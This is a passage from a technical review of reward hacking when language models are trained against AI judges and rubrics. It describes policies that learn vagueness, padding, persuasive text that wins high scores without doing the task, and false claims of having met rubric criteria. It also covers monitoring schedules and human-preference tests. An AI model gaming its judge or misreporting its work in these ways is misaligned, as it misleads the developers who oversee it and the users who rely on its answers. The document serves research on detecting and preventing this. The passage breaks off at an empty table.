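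A reward model can also learn to favour vagueness from preference data labelled for a different quality. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one labelled as better. The politer answers also tended to be less specific. In one pair about afternoon headaches, the politer answer omits caffeine withdrawal and eye strain, two possible causes that the other answer names. But the other answer is full of phrases such as "in many cases" and "it would often be advisable". A reward model trained on that pair would learn both to favour vagueness and to penalise uncertainty markers.

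### The judge's standards set the direction

The most direct evidence of cause comes from experiments that change only the reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* varied how heavily the errors its judge rated most serious, mainly false claims, counted against the policy. It used a version of the reward that compares the policy's errors with those in the reference caption and omits the phrase penalty.

| Weights for minor, medium and serious errors | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
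|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

As the penalty for false claims increased, the policy made fewer of them and left out more facts. Leaving out facts is different from hedging, but the penalty for ambiguous phrases had a similar effect on hedging, and the policy used fewer of these phrases as that penalty increased. Together with the other cases, these results support the view that whether hedging increases or decreases depends on what the judge is instructed to reward and penalize. Preferences outside those instructions also matter, since EMBER's judges were instructed only to decide whether an answer was correct and still marked down uncertainty markers.

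One policy could therefore learn to use fewer hedging words but more disclaimers. If its judge gives lower scores for "perhaps" and the rubric gives credit for a disclaimer, the policy should learn to state doubtful claims confidently and then add "consult a professional" at the end. Counting all hedges together would hide both changes.

Rewarding calibrated uncertainty is harder, because the judge would need an estimate of how likely the policy was to be wrong, and the policy's wording is a weak guide to that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They asked each model the same question several times and used a language model to check whether the new answers contradicted the first. They counted a model as confident in a claim if its new answers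 rarely contradicted it, which measures consistency rather than accuracy.

They then calculated the average confidence that went with each marker, such as "I think". When they used these averages to predict a model's confidence on new questions from the same dataset, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets it was between 0.12 and 0.29, so the same phrase could signal different levels of confidence in different datasets.

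Most models ranked their markers in a fairly similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A reward that penalized every marker would therefore remove words that now carry little reliable information about confidence, but it would not train the policy to use them accurately.

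## Does a stronger judge prevent the problem?

In the most direct comparison, a stronger judge cut the decline in answer quality by more than half but did not prevent it. Other experiments show that a judge can agree closely with a stronger model on a test set and still fail as a source of reward. Most of these results compare one language model's verdicts with another's, not with people's.

### The same policy under two judges

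Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy four times, once for each combination of prompts (medical or science) and judge (GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B), and kept all other training settings the same. GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run, which is partly why many developers still use weaker judges.

| | Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | Science, GPT-4o-mini | Science, GPT-OSS-120B |
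|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with the reference panel | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts giving credit that the panel withheld | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge's agreement with human experts (macro-F1) | 76.3 | 80.2 | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| Final answer length as a multiple of the original | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Change in overall quality (scale of 1 to 7) | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

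The last row comes from GPT-5.4, which rated the answers without access to the rubrics. By its ratings, the stronger judge reduced the fall in quality by 58% in medicine and 81% in science. The answers also grew less in length. But even in science, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy to the untrained one only 37.6% of the time.

Only the third row uses human judgments. Medical and science experts marked whether answers met about 3,200 rubric items in each subject. Macro-F1 measures how well a judge reproduces both their passes and their fails, with 100 as a perfect score. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel's members, which scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Some of the credit it gave and the panel withheld may therefore have been deserved. However, the experts marked answers from older models, using different rubrics, so this check doesn't show how accurate any of the judges were on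 the trained policies' answers.

The medical policies also differed on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 applied rubrics written by physicians. Both started at 0.214. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but the loss is 19% according to the scores they list. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed roughly level, ending at 0.316. Its final gain was about 60% larger than the other policy's. It met more of the physicians' criteria, but because HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, the result doesn't show whether readers would prefer its answers.

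Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each setting, and another team found the opposite order for the same two judges. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical prompts, using the same rubrics with each of five judges. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest on the English part of HealthBench, at 0.339, compared with 0.322 for the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.257 for the untrained model.

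GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, so the grades could have favoured the policy trained with it as judge. The researchers had a model from another family, GLM-5.3-Flash, regrade the answers, and the policies ranked similarly. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also did well on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. It averaged 40.0% over five runs, close to the 40.6% of the policy trained with the best single judge.

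Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge also produced the longest answers in this study. On 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts, the researchers cut off every answer at about 4,000 characters. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached that limit on 97% of prompts, compared with 43% for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini and 4% for the untrained model. Its cut-off answers scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, although they contained almost three times as much text. The cutoff can't fully explain the low score, because the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 reached the limit on 76% of prompts and still scored 0.317.

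In the first study, the judge decided separately whether an answer met each rubric item, while in the second it read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, with little or no reasoning beforehand. The starting policies and the rubrics also differed, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the order. GPT-OSS-120B was evidently not the stronger judge under every set of instructions.

### Three kinds of judge error

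To find out how the judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge newly credited a rubric item that all three panel members rejected. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented and based on the earlier question about a child's fever.

| Kind of error | Share of cases | Rubric item | What the answer says |
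|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met criterion | 36.0% | Gives the dose and the minimum time between doses | Gives the dose only |
| Inferred content | 34.6% | Explains why aspirin is unsafe for children | "Do not give aspirin." |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs medical help at once | "Babies need special care when they are ill." |

The judges accepted some criteria that were only partly met, although their prompt instructed them to reject a criterion if any part was missing, apart from examples introduced by phrases such as "for example". Most of these errors involved a criterion that joined two requirements when the answer met only one.

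GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges' errors were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also changed little during training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general difficulties of judging by rubric across models. A stronger judge therefore gives a policy fewer errors to exploit, but they are of the same kinds.

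All three kinds of error can reward breadth. An answer that touches briefly on ten topics gives a lenient judge ten chances to find a loose match or fill in a missing explanation. This may be one reason the answers grew more under GPT-4o-mini, although the researchers did not test this.

### Judges trained to imitate a stronger one

A developer who can't afford to run a strong judge throughout training could train a small one to imitate it. Liu and colleagues, a different team from Liu and Harrington's, tested this by fine-tuning small Qwen3 models on about 164,000 scores from a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

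Some of the small judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, mostly by copying the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B had written before its scores. The researchers then trained three policies on the small judges' scores and had GPT-OSS-120B score their answers to 1,000 new prompts. In the main results, "quality" means GPT-OSS-120B's score, because people did not rate the answers.

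For every policy trained on a judge that gave immediate scores, the training judge's scores rose, in most cases to the maximum, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

The policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that had copied the reasoning appeared to avoid the problem. GPT-OSS-120B's scores for them rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed rapidly. When the researchers read roughly 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it wasn't doing the tasks. It had learned to write text that persuaded the judge to give a high score, and it did so in every answer they read.

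The strategy also worked on judges that were not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed this small model above Gemini 2.5. A second policy, trained on a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The effect remained even though these scores included a correction for style.

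Using a different judge for evaluation was not enough to expose the failure. Arena-Hard-V2 used GPT-4.1 as the judge, with different prompts and pairwise comparisons instead of scores, but GPT-4.1 had the same weakness. Reading a few of the answers would have revealed the problem. The result was strongest for Llama-3.1-8B, and policies built on Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

Mahmoud and colleagues saw nothing similar when they used GPT-OSS-120B itself as the training judge. Their runs lasted fewer than 500 steps and may have ended too early to show the problem, but the two studies are hard to compare because their steps differ in size and their judges had different instructions.

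### Agreement on a fixed test set

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each small judge's scores matched those of GPT-OSS-120B on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
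| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | Became very high, through persuasion |
| 4B, own reasoning | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, copied reasoning | 89.3 | Became very high, through persuasion |
| 8B, own reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

The judges with "own reasoning" were trained by reinforcement learning to match the scores without seeing GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement but led to opposite results. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained with it still lost quality. Rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B improved the judge's performance on the test set but did not make it a safer source of reward.

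The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges on shorter reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B, averaging 43 tokens for one judge and 200 for another, compared with 982 for the full reasoning. Policies trained with the 43-token judge showed the most severe reward hacking. Those trained with the 200-token judge did better, but their average scores were still lower than with the full reasoning. More reasoning brought the policies closer to what GPT-OSS-120B rewarded, but the highest scores came from persuasion.

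A fixed test set can miss the errors that matter because it contains ordinary answers. Suppose a judge badly overrates a kind of answer that makes up one in 1,000 ordinary answers. A test of 738 examples has about a 48% chance of containing none of them, and one or two would hardly change the agreement score. But during training, the policy can learn to write that kind of answer every time. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that accuracy measured on other models' answers may be misleading when the policy's own answers are very different.

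A judge that proves accurate on the policy's own answers before training can still be exploited during training. In the mathematics experiments by Lyu and colleagues, where a program checked the verdicts, one judge was 97.9% accurate and another 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two kinds of empty answer on more than 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%. Because the researchers had planted these answers, the experiment doesn't show how often such exploitation would happen naturally.

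*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with almost identical accuracy on three standard tests. On one of them, HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B chose the better answer in 74.1% of pairs and RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically for judging, in 74.7%. The researchers used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

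The judges differed more in the reasons they gave. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's reasons didn't match the reference reasons in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one of the paper's examples, a person describes freezing during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer's bulleted list is easier to scan. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists rather than to be sympathetic.

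Two judges are too few to show that poor reasons caused the collapse, and a judge's stated reason may not be what determined its verdict. Lai and colleagues have better evidence from training judges to match both the correct verdict and the reference reason. They report that this produced better policies than training judges on the verdict alone. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and checked whether the judges' reasons matched them, so these measurements depend on a single model, although the researchers compared its checks with human annotators' checks.

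The same measure gives some support for using stronger judges. GPT-5's reasons failed to match in 10% to 21% of its correct verdicts when it answered without extended reasoning, and in 3% to 12% when it reasoned first. For GPT-OSS-120B the range was 16% to 41%.

Accuracy on a fixed test is still useful for rejecting bad judges. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores were a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. It concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. Unlike reinforcement learning, picking among finished answers doesn't change the policy, so the policy can't learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

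### Misapplied instructions and missing ones

A stronger judge can help when a weaker one misapplies its instructions, but not when the instructions themselves leave out something important.

In the fever example, a lenient judge might count a stock disclaimer added to Answer C as naming the signs that call for a doctor. That judge would be misapplying an instruction, and using a better judge corrects the error.

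Suppose Answer A, which earned 0.74, also contained three paragraphs on the history of the thermometer and a false claim that teething causes high fevers. The rubric covers neither addition, so the reward would stay at 0.74 however accurate the judge is. If the new paragraphs also mentioned fluids, the reward would rise to 0.92.

The weak judge and the instructions missing from the rubrics probably both affected the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini. The −0.95 under GPT-OSS-120B cannot reliably be attributed to the rubrics, or the remaining −1.31 to the weak judge, because GPT-OSS-120B still made errors and each figure comes from a single run. The better evidence for missing instructions is that the panel preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model when judging without them.

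A stronger judge can also misapply its instructions. Liu and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B to value precise instruction-following, but it still gave high scores to answers that did not do the task. They had seen answers designed to win high scores in preliminary tests and had already added rules against them. When they rewrote the instructions several times to target the new strategy directly, GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it. Stronger judges might do better, but the experiment did not test small judges that imitated a stronger judge's scores.

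## Which measurements during training show that score and quality are separating?

The training judge's score rises both when answers improve and when the policy learns to exploit the judge, so it can't reveal reward hacking. Developers therefore need other measurements at regular checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training). Some are counts that a program can make in seconds. Others need a second judge, or extra computation with the policy or the training judge. Most experiments that tested these measurements used another language model's verdict as the standard of quality, not a human reader's.

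### Counts at every checkpoint

The useful measurements are median answer length, the share of answers cut off at the length limit, headings per answer, hedging phrases per hundred words, and factual claims per answer. Measurement should start before training and use the same held-out prompts each time, since different prompts would also change the results.

Growing length is a weak warning by itself. Suppose two policies lengthen their answers by the same amount, and a judge outside the training scores them. These numbers are invented:

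| Step | Median length in tokens, both policies | Score, policy A | Score, policy B | A's gain per 100 added tokens | B's gain per 100 added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.40 | | |
| 100 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 500 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 600 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The score gain per added token distinguishes the policies, which length alone can't do. A's added text is still raising the judge's score, while B's last 100 tokens barely raised it. The ratio means little when length hardly changes. It also inherits any fault in the score, so if the judge gives a higher score for every extra paragraph, padding will look productive.

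The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B shows this weakness. On HealthBench, its score rose by about 0.08 for each thousand characters added, both up to step 225 and between steps 225 and 375, and then stopped rising. But the reference panel, which compared answers without the rubrics, rated the final policy worse overall than the untrained model on the same prompts.

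Longer answers can also be better. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models that gave longer answers to science questions than GPT-5 did and earned higher rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini. In the answers the researchers inspected, the extra text included derivations, stated assumptions and unit checks.

The share of answers cut off at the length limit matters because the limit hides further growth. Once most answers reach it, median length stops rising and the policy looks stable. Late in the main science run in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), every answer reached the limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

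Entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, can be a related warning sign. Low entropy means the policy is settling into a fixed way of writing. In the same science run, entropy averaged 0.295 between steps 300 and 600, compared with 0.347 in a run whose quality declined less. However, entropy also falls when a policy becomes more confident for good reasons, so a low value alone is not evidence of hacking.

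Hedging should be measured as a rate as well as a total, because a longer answer has room for more hedges. If a policy goes from three disclaimers in 150 words to five in 500, the total rises but the rate halves from 2 to 1 per hundred words. Uncertainty markers and disclaimers should be counted separately, since a judge may penalise one and reward the other.

With rubric rewards, developers can also track how many disclaimer items the policy meets. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of disclaimer weight the policy earned rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest rise in any category. On HealthBench, the disclaimer share rose less, from 45.4% to 56.2%. Language-model judges produced these figures, which measure items met rather than disclaimers written. Some of the items also require advice that a patient needs.

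Counting claims takes the most computation of these measurements, because a language model has to extract them. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints. More claims may mean more useful detail, so the count helps only if the model also checks which claims are false. Developers need both the number of false claims and the error rate.

### A second judge on held-out prompts

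Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to held-out prompts. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts, and the science test had 368 research questions. Both tests used different rubrics from those in training.

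For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the training judge's and reference judge's medical scores rose together at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the reference score fell by 21.5 points from a peak of 67.5% near step 200.

The warning sign is that the reference judge's score rises and then falls, not the size of the gap between the judges. If the reference judge always scores answers 10 points too low, its whole curve is lower but has the same shape. However, a bias that grows as the policy changes can also turn the curve downward. For example, if the reference judge penalizes long answers more than readers do, its score may fall as answers lengthen even though readers are satisfied. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves alone can't rule out such a bias.

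At step 600, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, credited 87.7% of the medical criteria, while the reference judge credited 48.7%. Almost all their disagreements were over criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and the reference judge did not. These made up 41.5% of all the criteria, while the reference judge alone credited 2.5%.

A reference score that stays high can also be misleading. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, still well above the untrained model's score. But when GPT-5.4, a member of the same panel, judged the answers without the rubrics, it rated the trained policy's far lower than the untrained model's. A second judge that uses the same rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out, so developers also need a rubric-free comparison. A judge from another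 model family may also overrate the same persuasive writing, as GPT-4.1 did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

Small falls in the average score can be due to chance. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint removes some of this variation, but a two-point fall at one checkpoint is still weak evidence. Several falls in a row are stronger evidence.

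The reference judge cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. If each training step produces 1,000 answers, the training judge grades 20,000 answers in 20 steps. Having the reference judge grade 1,000 answers at the end of those steps would roughly double the cost of judging, while grading 300 would add about 30%.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much of what the policy had just learned was real. They looked only at rubric items that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that every reference judge rejects:

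$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w N J}{\sum w N}$$

The sums cover every rubric item for every test prompt. $w$ is the item's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject the item and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the training judge newly credits ten items. Six have a weight of 1.0 and four a weight of 0.5, for a total of 8.0. All three reference judges reject three of the heavier items and one of the lighter ones, which have a combined weight of 3.5. The exploitation rate is 3.5/8.0, or 44%. An item that only two of the three judges reject does not count, so the rate tends to understate the problem.

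With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, on 300 held-out prompts in each subject. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The earlier check compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on other models' answers. The panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' "fail" marks about as well as each member's individual verdicts did.

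A rising rejection rate doesn't always mean more errors. Suppose the reference judges reject 39 of 100 equally weighted new credits early in training and 13 of 20 later. The rate rises from 39% to 65%, but the number of rejected credits falls by two thirds. This could happen if the policy runs out of real improvements, leaving mostly cases in which the judge's verdict changed by chance. Developers should therefore record the number of rejected credits as well as the rate.

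### The self-internalisation gap

The exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade every test answer. Mahmoud and colleagues devised another measurement, the self-internalisation gap, which needs only the rubrics and the policy's probabilities.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers, first with the rubric and then without it. The gap is the average difference:

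$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\right]$$

$\ell_{\text{prompt}}$ is the answer's average log-probability per token when the policy sees only the prompt, and $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$ is the average when it also sees the rubric. If $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$ is −0.80 and $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$ is −0.50, the gap is −0.30. If $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$ later rises to −0.65 and $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$ stays the same, the gap narrows to −0.15. Even without seeing the rubric, the policy has become more likely to write the kind of answer it writes when it sees the rubric. A gap that stops narrowing or widens again while the training score rises is a warning sign.

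This comparison works only if the answers written with the rubric in view are good and stay good. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel gave them an average score between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. The gap therefore narrowed because the ordinary answers came closer to those written with the rubric, not because the latter got worse.

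Across the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise early in training will usually correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked (came closest to zero) within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap and the panel's score peaked on the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score.

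However, the gap shows only whether the policy is getting closer to answers that meet the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing until the end, although the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. The exploitation rate did not indicate a problem either.

### Finding when hacking began

Wang, Hao and colleagues knew which feature they had planted in each CHERRL run, so they could define when hacking began. Their rule requires two signals to reach a threshold at the same time. The first is the reward gap, the average difference between scores with and without the planted bonus. The second is the share of top-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. The researchers averaged both signals over five steps to reduce noise.

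They tried three thresholds for the reward gap, from 0.08 to 0.12, and four for the share of answers, from 15% to 30%. The onset is the step that the 12 combinations of thresholds gave most often. With a bonus of 0.5, a reward gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers receive the bonus.

In ordinary training, developers have no unbiased score and don't know which feature to look for. They can substitute a reference judge's score, but they still have to suspect a feature before they can count it. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent to find suspicious features in the training log, using the language model Qwen3.5-plus with tools for reading answers and running calculations. It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears and searches for the step at which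 it began to spread.

| Run | Onset under the rule | Range across the 12 combinations | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closings | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, three-part layout | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

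The agent's average error was 20 steps. Most of this came from the layout run, in which the feature spread slowly, though the estimate still fell within the range. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had an average error of 33 steps with the same language model. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The specialised agent cost about 5 cents per run, much less than regular grading by a reference judge.

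These results probably overstate how well the agent would work during live training. It had the complete log, including late answers in which the shortcut was obvious. All six runs also contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent's diagnosis could be wrong even when its timing was nearly right. In the HealthBench run where the shortcut was using particular words, it was only five steps early but blamed growing length, even though it cited the planted closing phrase as evidence.

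### Making the judge quote its evidence

Researchers can also have a judge recheck its own marks under stricter instructions. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this after training two policies on science rubrics, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The first policy was initially trained to imitate complete answers from a larger model that was given the rubrics and told to maximise the score. The second instead wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's word probabilities.

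By step 600, the first policy often described a good answer instead of giving one. When a physics problem asked for a derivation, it claimed to have written at least 7,000 words and to have met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave it full marks. The second policy supplied formulas and scored 0.648.

The researchers checked the scores in three stages. First, a program searched the answers for phrases that mentioned the rubric or claimed that the answer was correct. It flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's. Qwen3-32B then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited. Finally, the researchers removed credit for a criterion if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer.

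The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.422 after regrading, then to 0.404 after the check on quotations. Nearly all the fall came from regrading, so the judge could recognise most of the empty answers once its instructions described the problem. Changing the instructions won't always work, though. When Liu and colleagues rewrote them for GPT-OSS-120B, it still missed the persuasive answers.

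The second policy's average barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. More than 98% of its answers kept their original scores, so the small change doesn't show that regrading is fair to good answers.

The phrase search can miss new shortcuts and flag legitimate answers. In another run, the policy wrote outlines that told the reader what to discuss, without discussing it. To find these, the researchers flagged answers with at least five bullet points that began with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896, this rule flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule would also flag a useful list of instructions.

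Regrading of this kind detects missing content but not verbosity, because an answer three times longer than necessary may still contain a suitable quotation for every criterion. In a similar set of instructions, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini not to penalise headings or "verbose organization".

### A monitoring schedule

The earliest onset in CHERRL was at step 68, and the reference scores in the two main runs by Yang and colleagues peaked around steps 200 and 240. Checking every 20 to 25 steps would give at least two readings before step 68. The intervals below are only starting points, because a step covers a different amount of training in each experiment. The experiments also did not test these intervals in combination.

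| When | What to measure | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Every count and reference score, on about 300 held-out prompts | None; these are the baseline |
| Every checkpoint | Length, cut-off answers, headings, each kind of hedging, entropy | A sharp change from the baseline |
| Every 20–25 steps | Reference judge's score, including the gain per added token | The score falls several times in a row while the training score rises |
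| Every 20–25 steps, if a reference judge costs too much | Self-internalisation gap | The gap stops narrowing or widens |
| Every 100 steps | Rubric-free comparison with the untrained model | The untrained model wins more often than before |
| After any warning | Exploitation rate, log-reading agent, regrading with quotations | Rejected credits increase, a shortcut spreads or scores collapse |

Someone should also read about 20 randomly chosen answers at each 100-step check and after any warning. If one answer in ten has a particular fault, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

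If the warning proves correct, developers can return to an earlier checkpoint, provided they have saved it.

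## How can a finished model be tested against human preference?

In the most direct test, people see two answers to the same prompt, one from the model before training and one from the trained model, and say which they prefer without knowing which model wrote each. The judge compares the same pairs. If training has improved the answers, people should prefer the trained model's about as often as the judge does. They will prefer them less often than the judge does if the model has only learned to write what the judge favors.

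### Running the comparison

The prompts should be new to the policy and similar to those its users will send. People see each pair of answers in random order, and the judge is given both orders. If the training judge scores answers one at a time, the higher-scoring answer wins. A reference judge should also compare the pairs.

The instructions given to raters need as much care as the prompts, because they can decide the result. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare trained policies with the untrained model, without rubrics, under two sets of instructions. One policy won 20.7% of comparisons under the first set and 88.6% under the second. People may be less sensitive to wording, but a person told to reward completeness will also choose differently from one told to penalise padding.

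The evaluator then compares the two win rates. Suppose the judge prefers the trained model in 80% of pairs and people prefer it in 71%. This gap doesn't prove that the judge is biased, because random choices pull the human win rate towards 50%. If people shared the judge's preference but guessed on 30% of the pairs, their win rate would be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71%. But guessing can't push the human win rate below 50%. If people clearly prefer the untrained model while the judge prefers the trained one, the judge is wrong by their standard.

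Pair-by-pair agreement between the judge and people is more informative than their overall win rates. Suppose the judge and the human majority disagree on 60 of 200 pairs. If the judge prefers the trained model's answer in 30 of the 60, its errors cancel out and the two win rates are equal. If it prefers the trained model's answer in 50, its win rate for that model is 20 percentage points too high. Developers should also measure agreement on pairs of answers generated before fine-tuning. If the judge agrees with people on those pairs but not on pairs that include an answer from the trained model, training has probably moved the model towards answers that the judge misjudges.

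### How many comparisons are enough?

The usual standard is a test with 80% power at the 5% level. Such a test detects a real preference of the stated size four times in five, and reports a preference where none exists only one time in 20. If people truly prefer the trained model in a share $p$ of comparisons, the number needed to tell this from an even split is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

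where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. It takes about 195 comparisons to tell 60% from 50%, and about 780 to tell 55% from 50%. With only 100 comparisons, a test would miss a true 60% preference about half the time.

These numbers count only decided comparisons. If 40% of pairs end in a tie, 195 decided comparisons require 325 prompts. Three votes on each of 65 prompts also give less information than one vote on each of 195, because people who read the same two answers tend to agree.

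Showing that the judge exaggerates a gain takes more data than showing that the gain exists. To distinguish a 70% win rate under the judge from a 60% win rate under human raters, a developer would need about 350 verdicts from each if the verdicts were independent. Using the same pairs of answers for both usually lowers that number, because people and judges tend to agree on the easy pairs.

### A gain that largely held, and one that did not

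Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of this test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that combined a rubric score, an overall mark and the results of programs that checked explicit requirements such as word counts. They then took 150 prompts from two writing benchmarks and Arena-Hard and compared the model's answers from before and after training. Four language models judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people judged each pair in random order.

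| | Preferred the trained model | Tie | Preferred the untrained model | Trained model's share of decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
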